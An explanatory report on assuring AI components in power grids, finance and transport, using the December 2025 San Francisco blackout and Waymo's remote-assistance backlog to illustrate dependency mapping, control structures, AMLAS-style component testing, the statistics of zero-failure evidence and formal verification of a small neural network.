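# Assuring AI components in power grids, financial systems and transport

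## What the AI components do and why their connections matter

Power grids, financial markets and transport networks now contain software trained on data to do jobs such as forecasting a region's electricity use for the next day, scoring loan applicants and driving cars. An *AI component* is a trained model, with the software around it, that does one defined job inside a larger system. The larger system, which usually existed long before the model, has many other parts, a few of which are also trained on data.

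*Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system will behave acceptably in its stated conditions. For instance, a grid operator gains some assurance about a demand forecaster by comparing its predictions with several years of metered demand and finding the errors small enough for the available reserves to cover. An *assurance case* is the structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. For the forecaster, the claim might be that errors stay under 3% in ordinary weather. The comparison is the evidence, and the argument must include a reason to expect next year to resemble the years compared.

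The comparison is also an example of *component evidence*, which comes from testing or analysing one component alone, with its surroundings fixed or simulated. Here the surroundings are fixed, because recorded demand cannot react to the forecaster's predictions.

How much harm a wrong output can do depends partly on the component's authority. Some components only advise a person, who then decides. Others act within limits that people set and pass the harder cases to them, and some act alone.

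### Power grids

Grid control rooms use AI mostly for advice. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), its engineers have built two forecasting tools, one for the charge held in the grid's batteries and one for large flexible loads, which are very big customers whose consumption can vary widely. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead and update every hour. The main forecast averages the results of seven fairly conventional models, and a separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. Staff consult the results on an internal web platform, and the tools don't switch any equipment on or off.

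ERCOT is also developing a tool to spot faulty market prices. Most of its pricing anomalies came from bad input data to the program that dispatches power stations. The current rule-based checks could miss some problems for more than six months.

Research systems can explain more, but they have no more authority to act. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* uses large language models to run scheduling and outage simulations and to explain the results to an operator in plain language. Its developers have tested it on standard grid models and present it as a co-pilot.

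This caution is common among grid operators. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% for daily operations such as load forecasting. For critical decisions, they preferred software that advises them.

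AI has more authority on the customer's side of the grid. Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, studied one application that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings and another that moves electricity use to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until evening. Both act on their own within limits, such as the temperature a building must keep. In the researchers' model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, the building controller more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%.

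### Finance

Some banks use learned models at several stages of lending: screening applicants, scoring them, pricing the loan and setting money aside against default. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the use of AI in credit risk management was still at an early stage overall, while insurers already used AI-based models widely for pricing and underwriting. Trading firms used established techniques such as decision trees to improve the predictions their algorithms use. Models that trade autonomously did not yet appear to be widely deployed.

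The best figures on how much authority AI has to make decisions come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of firms regulated by the Bank, the Financial Conduct Authority or both. In the survey, 55% of AI uses involved some degree of automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the model makes a range of decisions and a person oversees the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. Most models did jobs of low importance to the firm.

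Those numbers are becoming dated, and the autonomous share may well be higher by now. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes an industry moving from classical machine learning towards systems that act more autonomously. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* mentions that a new survey is under way.

### Transport

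Automated vehicles have the most authority of any component described here. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Earlier in 2026, it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. California alone had about 51,000 rides a day in September, according to a regulator's data used in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). The vehicle drives itself, but its software sends some questions to remote staff, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) explains.

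The safety evidence for individual driverless vehicles is strong, although Waymo compiles the data on its own vehicles. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer injury crashes, and there were 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. These figures are stronger evidence than simulator results because they come from real streets. But they are averages over single vehicles on mostly ordinary days, which makes them much like evidence about a single component.

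Navigation apps have the least authority, since a driver can ignore them. They have still managed to change the traffic of whole neighbourhoods.

### One car on the side street, then four hundred

In an invented example, an accident slows a main road so that the trip along it takes 25 minutes. A side street takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 20 cars on it. A tester who sends one car down the side street finds that the navigation app's detour saves about 15 minutes. The saving disappears if the app sends 300 cars, and with 400 cars the side street takes 30 minutes, five minutes longer than the main road. The app's estimate was correct for the empty street but became wrong because so many drivers followed it.

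Something like this happened in Los Angeles, where apps steered commuters around congested freeways and through the steep residential streets of Sherman Oaks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015). Alexandre Bayen, a Berkeley researcher, simulated a freeway after an accident, once with no drivers using routing apps and once with 20% using them. With the apps, congestion built up at the off-ramps and put more traffic on the freeway, as Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) reports. Waze, one of the app makers, told the San Francisco radio station KALW (2017) that its app relieves traffic by spreading cars across the grid. Bayen agreed that apps can do that at first. But when large numbers of drivers follow them, the drivers leave the main road together and form a bottleneck where they rejoin it.

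Residents responded by logging fake accidents so that the apps would send drivers elsewhere. Some towns installed speed bumps, and Leonia, New Jersey, closed many streets to through traffic at commuting hours. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) adds that traffic engineers, whose assumptions about driver behaviour no longer held, could make decisions that worsened the congestion. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets* reports that the surface of smaller roads, which were not built for heavy traffic, deteriorated and that pedestrians faced new dangers. A fixed rule that gives each driver the fastest route would have the same effects without any machine learning.

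The main difficulty in assuring a component inside infrastructure is that the component and others like it change the conditions in which they operate. A test shows that a component behaves acceptably under one set of conditions. The result applies in service only if the test also covered the changed conditions, and testing one component alone cannot establish that.

The same pattern appeared when RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a working grid, giving AI to more and more of its operators. Performance held up "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold", then began to slip. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret those actions and respond. The result comes from a model in a working paper, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how many operators with AI it would take on a real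 grid.

The Bank of England points out that even if each firm manages its own risks well, their collective response to a shock can threaten the financial system, because no single firm has the information or the incentive to consider their combined effect.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation run by the utility PG&E cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a vehicle asks remote staff to confirm that it may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers. The waiting vehicles added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

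The power network, the traffic signals and the road traffic are *layers*, systems stacked on or beside each other. A *dependency* exists when the state of one component or layer affects another, whether through a physical flow, data, location, money or a shared supplier. The signals, for example, depended on the substation for current. *Margin* is the spare capacity between normal operation and the point at which something fails or disconnects. Waymo's remote staff had spare time on a normal day, a margin that the spike used up. A *cascade* is a sequence of failures in which each one raises the load or stress that causes the next. The textbook example is a power line that disconnects, so that its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which overload in turn. In San Francisco the load consisted of questions and stationary cars.

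During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to city officials citing Waymo's data (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) instead reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The figures probably count stoppages rather than cars, because one car can stop several times and Waymo's entire fleet, spread over five metropolitan areas, then numbered a little over 2,500. People had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo vehicles also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

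Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead signals. This is plausible, but nobody has published an estimate of how much its own vehicles added. Its account of the confirmation checks is more useful for assurance. The company introduced them as a precaution in its early deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. They are prudent for a single car, but in this outage they became a shared bottleneck for the fleet. A legal commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, a jam that is hard to clear if the operator treats each vehicle as independent.

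The crash figures to June 2026 cover the day of the blackout, but a car stopped in a junction in front of an ambulance does not raise the injury-crash rate. The vehicle's crash record could therefore stay excellent throughout the blackout.

### What a learned component adds

Engineers have long worked on the problems that arise when systems interact, and these problems can occur without AI. In the financial crisis of 2008, for example, many institutions mispriced the same risks. Machine learning makes such problems harder in several ways.

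Testers can check a conventional controller's behaviour against its specification. A learned model infers its behaviour from examples, so the examples partly replace the specification. They provide little information about conditions they do not contain, which are often the conditions that matter most. The Bank of England expects AI models to have particular difficulty with historically unprecedented shocks, and CSIS warns that grid operators will find it hard to verify a model's outputs before they make system-wide changes.

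Learned models also change often. ERCOT expects to tune its models continuously because the grid keeps changing, and some advanced models update themselves as new data arrives. After the blackout, Waymo began sending its whole fleet an update with more information about regional outages. The update may well be an improvement, but the earlier evidence came from vehicles that didn't have it.

Many operators may also run the same model. In the 2024 UK survey, a third of AI uses came from third parties, up from 17% two years before, and the three largest suppliers accounted for 44% of reported model providers and 73% of cloud providers, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. If a widely used model misjudges a type of borrower, many lenders will misprice the same kind of loan at the same time. A fault at a shared supplier can also spread quickly. In July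 2024, a flawed update from the security firm CrowdStrike caused a worldwide IT outage that interrupted banking and payment services. The cause was a software update rather than a learned model's decision, but an update to a shared model could spread a fault in the same way.

Assurance therefore starts with a map of what the component depends on and what depends on it. The assurer then tests the component alone and checks what its official approval covers. The next steps are to look for hazards between components, decide whether evidence from individual components is enough, calculate how far a failure could spread and, where necessary, test components together. The assurer uses the results to set limits and fallbacks, and records the whole argument in an assurance case, which needs maintenance for as long as the component runs.

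## Drawing the boundary and mapping the dependencies

An assurer can't study everything a component might touch, so they must first decide where the system ends. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Nancy Leveson's method for finding hazards. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) draws the boundary around whatever the system's designers and operators can at least partly control. The engineers of a nuclear power plant, for instance, can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind that would carry the material to a city.

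The map has to reach further than the boundary. A robotaxi company can't repair a substation, but it needs to know what its cars will do when one burns. The assurer starts from the component and asks five questions. For a robotaxi, the answers might begin like this:

- **What can it change?** The car moves, stops and takes up road space.
- **What does it read?** It uses its sensors, a stored map, the state of the traffic signals and messages from its operator.
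- **Which resources does it share?** It shares remote staff, depots and a mobile network with the rest of the fleet, and the road with everybody.
- **Who supplies it?** The electricity utility, the network operators and the software developers all do.
- **Who reacts to its outputs?** Other drivers, bus crews, firefighters and emergency dispatchers do.

Each answer identifies some neighbours. The assurer asks the same questions about each of them, then about their neighbours, and stops along any branch where the effects fall below a stated size. Without that threshold, the mapping ends when the assurer runs out of time. For the robotaxi, the threshold might be a two-minute delay to an ambulance.

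The wait has to be checked against the two-minute limit for the whole fleet on a bad day. One car that waits 30 seconds for advice is well within the limit, and an assurer who checks only that car will look no further, but waits could exceed the limit when 800 cars need the same staff.

### Four kinds of dependency

In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) divide the links between infrastructures into four kinds. They cite the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite and California's long power crisis as evidence that trouble in one infrastructure affects others directly and indirectly.

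A *physical* dependency exists when one system needs the material output of another. Traffic signals need current from a substation, and a power station may need gas from a pipeline. A *cyber* dependency exists when a system needs information sent over a communications network, as a robotaxi does when it requests remote advice.

A *geographic* dependency exists when a single local event can affect several systems because they are close together. A flooded tunnel, for example, may cut otherwise unrelated power and telephone cables. A *logical* dependency is any link that is not physical, cyber or geographic. It usually runs through prices, rules or human decisions, such as several hundred drivers choosing the same side street.

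The labels are useful mainly because each kind of link has to be found in a different way. An engineer can find physical and cyber links by following pipes, cables and data feeds, and geographic links by overlaying maps of several networks. To find logical links, someone has to read the operating rules and contracts and ask people what they would do if conditions changed. Analysts have tended to neglect logical links, perhaps because there is no physical connection to trace.

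A connection can also belong to more than one kind. A robotaxi's request for confirmation is a cyber dependency because it travels over a network, and also a logical one because the car sends it under a company rule.

### From the substation to the ambulance

The San Francisco power failure of 20 December 2025 involved all four kinds of dependency. PG&E's outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, when roughly 130,000 customers had no power (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

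Waymo (2026) gave its own timeline in a 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the area without power at some point. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with the dark traffic signals.

At about 3 pm, Waymo's own facilities lost power, and the company began to call some cars back to the depot. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending remote staff far more requests for confirmation than usual. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and tried to park the remaining cars or bring them back.

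According to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the ambulance that a stationary Waymo delayed by 40 minutes had set out at 5:14 pm. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. At 5:32, firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where another Waymo blocked one of their units. A dispatcher who called about that car was still on hold at 5:53.

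Between roughly 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline and spent more than two and a half hours on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reported that, at a city hearing in March, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests that had delayed its cars. The hotline the city used to report stuck cars therefore slowed down while cars were getting stuck.

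Suspending the service didn't clear the streets at once. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm. Seven of the incidents involved Waymos blocking public transit, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. The agency warns these counts are probably too low because staff were busy with the emergency. It also says it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout using its records.

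Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, but cautions that some were unrelated to dark signals and that cars resumed driving by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. Both points are fair, but the percentage doesn't show how long the cars were stopped or whom they delayed.

### A map with the remote staff on it

The company reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, or roughly eight per car. This is decent evidence that a single car can cross a dark junction, but an assurer can't use it to work out how many cars can request help at the same time.

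In a map of one car, one line runs to the remote staff, who usually answer promptly. In a map of the fleet, the lines converge:

```
                           +--> car 1 ----+
                           |              |
substation --> traffic ----+--> car 2 ----+--> remote assistance
               signals     |     ...      |    staff
                           +--> car 829 --+
```

The substation is a shared cause, because its failure can knock out many signals at once, and the staff are a shared resource. An assurer who saw both together would want to know how many requests the staff could answer in a minute. Waymo (2026) later reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. If all 829 cars in the blackout area had needed an answer at the same moment, each agent would have had about 12 cars to handle, even if every agent worldwide had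 been free to help San Francisco.

Such a queue can form suddenly once requests exceed what the staff can handle. In an invented example, 40 agents are free and each check takes a minute, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. If requests rise by two-thirds, to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait another five minutes.

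In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that the requests were also poorly sorted. An agent who treats each car as independent and answers in order of arrival may clear one to proceed when another Waymo is stopped in front of it. This would make the delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would. Smith called this speculation, and he wrote most of it before Waymo had explained the backlog.

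Waymo could probably have drawn this map before December. It called the outage a unique challenge, but Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable", as Smart Cities Dive reported. Experts often find failures foreseeable afterwards, but Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency planning that took account of overwhelmed remote assistants. Waymo also knew each link separately, because it had written the rule for dark signals, introduced the checks and employed the staff. The new factor was the number of cars using all three at once.

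Robotaxis depend on the power network, but they can also affect it by blocking streets that emergency crews need, so the map needs a line in each direction. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, they found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to take time to move it so that other units could get in. This was well before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably doesn't explain why the car was blocking traffic.

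### Looking for missing feedback

A dependency map shows what affects what. Leveson and Thomas add a second diagram, the *control structure*, which shows what controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Controllers with more authority go higher on the page. Downward arrows are control actions, such as an instruction to stop, and upward arrows are feedback. Every controller also has a *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls. If feedback is late or missing, the process model becomes inaccurate, and the controller can give a harmful order even when its reasoning is sound.

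The drawing itself can expose some faults. A controller may have no upward arrow from the thing it commands. Someone may receive plenty of feedback but have no downward arrow with which to act on it, or two controllers may send conflicting orders to the same component. For the San Francisco blackout, the structure would include at least these three controllers:

| Controller | What it could do | Feedback missing that evening |
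|---|---|---|
| City emergency department | Send "avoid the area" messages and call the hotline | Prompt word on where the cars were and whether service had stopped |
| Waymo's fleet managers | Suspend the service and recall cars | An automatic alert when requests about dark signals surged |
| Driving software in each car | Cross, wait or ask for advice | A signal that the whole region had lost power |

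The city's row is the most awkward because the city had a great deal of information about blocked streets but no power to regulate the company. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes the mayor texting the locations of stuck cars to Waymo's chief executive. The texts suggest nobody told him straight away when the service stopped. At 8:24 pm, after the two had spoken by phone, the chief executive wrote that all the cars had pulled over or were heading back to base.

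The fleet managers also had poor information about how long the outage would last. PG&E's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and Waymo didn't suspend service immediately, partly so that passengers could finish their trips.

Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow in a control structure doesn't mean the order will be obeyed. The city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 pm telling operators to keep their cars away from the Grant Avenue fire, and a Waymo was blocking the street by 5:43. The assurer has to ask what happens if an order arrives late or has no effect.

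Waymo has since added two of the missing arrows. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo manager told the hearing that with that information, the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, ABC7 News reported. This should greatly reduce the staff's workload, but every car in the region now also depends on someone setting the mark correctly and on the message reaching the car.

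### Half a million home chargers

The same procedure works for a component that has not failed yet. In an invented example, a company runs a learned scheduler for 500,000 home car chargers of 7 kW each. The scheduler reads the electricity price, starts the chargers when the price falls, and makes sure each car is ready by morning. Customers pay less for electricity without having to start the charging themselves at night.

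| Question | Answer for the scheduler | Kind of dependency |
|---|---|---|
| What can it change? | When each charger draws power from the local cable and the wider grid | Physical |
| What does it read? | The price feed, each battery's charge and each driver's departure time | Cyber |
| Which resources does it share? | Street transformers with other homes; networks and data centres with other firms | Physical, cyber, geographic |
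| Who supplies it? | The model's developer, the price-feed provider, the cloud host and the charger makers | Cyber |
| Who reacts to its outputs? | The grid operator, electricity traders and rival schedulers that follow the same price | Logical |

The electricity market is the first neighbouring system to examine. When the price is low, the scheduler starts the chargers, which raises demand and can raise the next price the scheduler reads. Its input therefore partly reflects its own earlier decisions. One charger has no visible effect on the price, but together the chargers can draw up to 3.5 GW.

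Each layer needs its own stopping size, based on the margin in that layer. Suppose the company follows any effect on the national grid larger than 50 MW, which would take about 7,100 chargers starting together. A street transformer with 280 kW to spare can take only 40 more chargers, so a limit in megawatts would leave it off the map.

A control structure for the chargers has gaps too. The scheduler gets no feedback from the street transformers and no information about what rival schedulers are about to do. The grid operator can see demand climbing but can't send commands to the chargers. Neither gap would show up in a list of the scheduler's inputs, since the scheduler has all the data it was designed to use.

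### How maps go wrong

Many dependency maps cover only what a company owns or what one of its departments manages. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout trouble appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A team responsible only for the driving software could have mapped the car accurately and still left out the office where people responded to its requests.

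Company secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find out the rest. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the total three weeks later. SFMTA says the city still can't see the confidential reports that would help it work out how long the stops lasted and how close they were to fire stations or transit lines.

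The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with robotaxis, complained that Waymo had also left out the number of confirmation requests and the response times. Anyone calculating how close the staff were to their limit would need both figures. Seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, and none disclosed how often its staff have to step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

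Maps can also miss a supplier that nobody deals with directly. The day after service resumed, several experts suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the remote staff, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported. Waymo later blamed the volume of requests and didn't mention a network failure, but the dependency is real. Two mobile operators may look independent but rely on the same substation, and a map that stops at the operators won't show it. A US commission on infrastructure concluded in the 1990s that technical complexity could hide such links until a major failure, as *System and Sector Interdependencies* recounts.

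Other maps were accurate at first but went out of date. After the blackout, Waymo said it was refining the confirmation checks from its early deployment "to match our current scale". Problems with the hotline had appeared before the blackout. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, city dispatchers made five calls to it, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company. San Francisco now wants regulators to make operators revise their emergency plans whenever their fleets or service areas grow, so the map would be updated when growth makes it outdated.

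A company may also update only the part of the map that failed last time. For example, marking a region as blacked out does not help a car that has run out of charge. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on July 4, 2026.

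## Testing and verifying the component on its own

Once the assurer has a map, the next step is to check whether the component does its own task well enough. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at the University of York, sets out a procedure for this in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains a revised version using an imaginary car that has to recognise stop signs.

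Engineers have applied AMLAS to a sepsis treatment adviser, a wildfire alarm and an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. The process involves a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which covers the emergency brake, reports that it yields 34 items of evidence. None of these applications is in a power grid or a bank, but the steps would be much the same there.

### From a missed stop sign to a number

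The assurer starts by writing down the *operating domain*, the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested the component. For the stop-sign detector, this includes the country, the weather, the light and the type of camera. For an electricity demand forecaster, it would include the region, the seasons and the highest and lowest demand.

The requirements come from hazards in the larger system. If the car misses a stop sign, it may enter a junction at speed. The assurer decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Dividing that number by the number of signs in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the car can miss it in a few of them, but it must recognise the sign while there is still enough distance to brake on a wet road.

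Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements for the detector:

- It must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.
- It must report a sign that doesn't exist in fewer than 1% of frames, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These numbers depend on the rest of the car. If the camera takes 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means a false stop sign about every three seconds. The car can still drive safely if other software ignores signs that appear in only one frame. But successive frames look almost the same, so a detector that is wrong in one is likely to be wrong in the next. The false sign may then last long enough to make the car brake.

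The team then translates the requirements into a score it can measure during training. The worked example uses mean average precision, which combines missed, false and misplaced detections, and sets a minimum of 0.90. A detector can do poorly on one requirement and still score well if it does well on the others, so the team also has to show that a detector scoring 0.90 meets all three.

AMLAS makes the big assumption that somebody has already identified the right hazards. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) draw on long experience of assuring critical systems such as flight controls. They report that the faults behind modern aircraft accidents lay in the safety requirements, and that no accident came from a failure to check the system against them. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the requirements did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor.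 A team can therefore test a component thoroughly against its requirements and still miss a hazard that they leave out.

### Data that cover the domain

AMLAS asks for evidence of four properties in the data:

| Property | What the assurer checks | In the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the data match the conditions of use | The images came from Germany, so the team had to remove signs that UK roads don't have |
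| Accuracy | Whether the labels are right | Trained staff drew a box around each sign, and the team checked a random sample |
| Balance | Whether each type of sign appears often enough | There were too many speed limits and too few wildlife warnings |
| Completeness | Whether the data include all the relevant conditions | Heavy rain was rare, so the team added synthetic images |

Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The worked example varies six conditions, including rain, fog and damage to the sign, and gives each three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. At 100 images each, the team would need 172,800 images of stop signs alone, although it could leave out combinations that never occur. With more conditions, it soon becomes impossible to collect enough images, and the team has to assume that the component will behave sensibly in cases that fall between its examples.

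The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train the model on one and use another to choose between candidate models. A separate group keeps the third, the verification set, away from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the model until it passed.

The verification set should contain plenty of difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk, because they help to find faults. But most signs on the road are easy to see, so the component's failure rate on this set is a poor estimate of its failure rate on the road. To estimate the rate on the road, the assurer needs a random sample of the situations the component will operate in.

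### What zero failures can show

Suppose a component passes 3,000 such trials without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of passing all *n* of them is:

```
(1 - p)^n
```

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. This is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true failure rate were any higher, a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance. For 3,000 trials, the bound is one failure in 1,000. If the component fails once, the tester needs about 4,750 trials to support the same claim.

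Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts.

The trials must also be independent. If a detector correctly identifies the stop sign in all 3,000 video frames of a test, but the frames show only 100 different signs, the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. A forecaster that predicts the next day's demand needs more than eight years to make 3,000 predictions, and those from the same heat wave are not fully independent.

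Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this problem using the protection system of a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming that tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software can be very likely to pass a long series of related tests even when its failure rate is unacceptably high. They recommend including doubts about independence in the calculation, which gives a more cautious bound.

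What counts as a trial also depends on the claim. The San Francisco blackout gave Waymo more than 7,000 trials of how one car crosses a dark junction, though these were related, and only one trial of how the fleet copes with an outage of that size.

### One failure in a billion hours

Passenger aircraft have to meet a much stricter standard. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none should occur in the working life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put this limit at about one failure in a billion hours.

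By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to support that claim. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce the time to 340 years. Bloomfield and Rushby use one billion hours because they ask for less confidence. After *n* hours without a failure, the odds of getting through another *n* are about even. Neither amount of testing is feasible. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion decades earlier in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

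Aircraft still get approved because engineers also examine the design and construction until they have good reason to believe that the system contains few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers are 95% confident that it has none, *n* failure-free hours of testing let them expect about 10*n* more. So 10,000 hours of testing, which is feasible, can justify expecting no failures in the 100,000 hours that a few new aircraft might fly in their first year. Experience from that year then helps justify the same expectation for the next, when more aircraft are in service.

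Philip Koopman, the automated-vehicle expert who called the blackout trouble foreseeable, objects to extending trust in this way when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree. They also accept that early users carry more of the risk, even when the initial risk is tolerable.

Engineers can't start from the conclusion that a neural network is probably free of faults, because they can't inspect its internal workings well enough. This is the main reason Bloomfield and Rushby think testing can't provide very high confidence in a learned component. They would trust the component less and have simpler, better-understood mechanisms check it while it runs.

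Not every component needs such high confidence. If a grid has enough reserves to cover a bad demand forecast, one bad forecast in 1,000 may be acceptable, and a tester can check that given enough time. Cars are harder to test. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident to support a claim that it is no worse than human drivers, and about three billion to show that it is ten times better. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 are close to the lower figure but less than a tenth of the higher one, even if none had involved a death. The company also changed its software during that time, so the same component didn't drive all those miles.

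### Bounding the output for every input

Testing checks a component on only some of its possible inputs. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a component has a stated property for every input in a given set, including untested ones. For a neural network, the proof usually bounds the outputs over the whole set.

Grid operators could use this on neural networks that approximate *optimal power flow*, the calculation of how much each power station should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any equipment. A trained network can give an answer very quickly, but following that answer might overload a line.

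In an invented example, a town needs between 50 and 200 MW. A cheap power station supplies it through a line that can carry 100 MW, and an expensive station in the town supplies the rest. The correct rule is to use the cheap station for the first 100 MW. A tiny neural network has learned roughly this rule from examples. For a demand of *d* megawatts, it calculates:

```
h = max(0, d - 95)
cheap station's output = d - 0.9 x h
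```

The value *h* comes from the network's only hidden neuron, which is off when demand is below 95 MW. If a tester tries hundreds of demands up to 145 MW, the line never carries more than 100 MW and every test passes.

To check the whole range, a verifier could bound each step separately. Demand is at most 200 MW and *h* is at least zero, so the cheap station produces at most 200 MW. This bound is true but useless, because the station could reach 200 MW only if the neuron were off at the highest demand, which can't happen.

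The verifier gets a better answer by treating the two states of the neuron separately:

- When the neuron is off, the cheap station's output equals demand, so it is at most 95 MW.
- When the neuron is on, the output is 0.1*d* + 85.5, which reaches 105.5 MW at a demand of 200 MW.

The verifier has therefore proved that 5.5 MW is the largest violation any demand in the range can cause. The engineers can retrain the network with a lower line limit, or keep 5.5 MW of the line's capacity in reserve.

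Each neuron can be on or off, so a network with 50 neurons could have more than a quadrillion cases to check. Verification programs avoid checking most of them one by one by proving that many neurons stay on or stay off throughout the input range, or that a rough bound is enough to settle some cases. The computation can still grow very quickly with the size of the network and the range of inputs. A real grid also has many lines and generators, each with its own limit to check.

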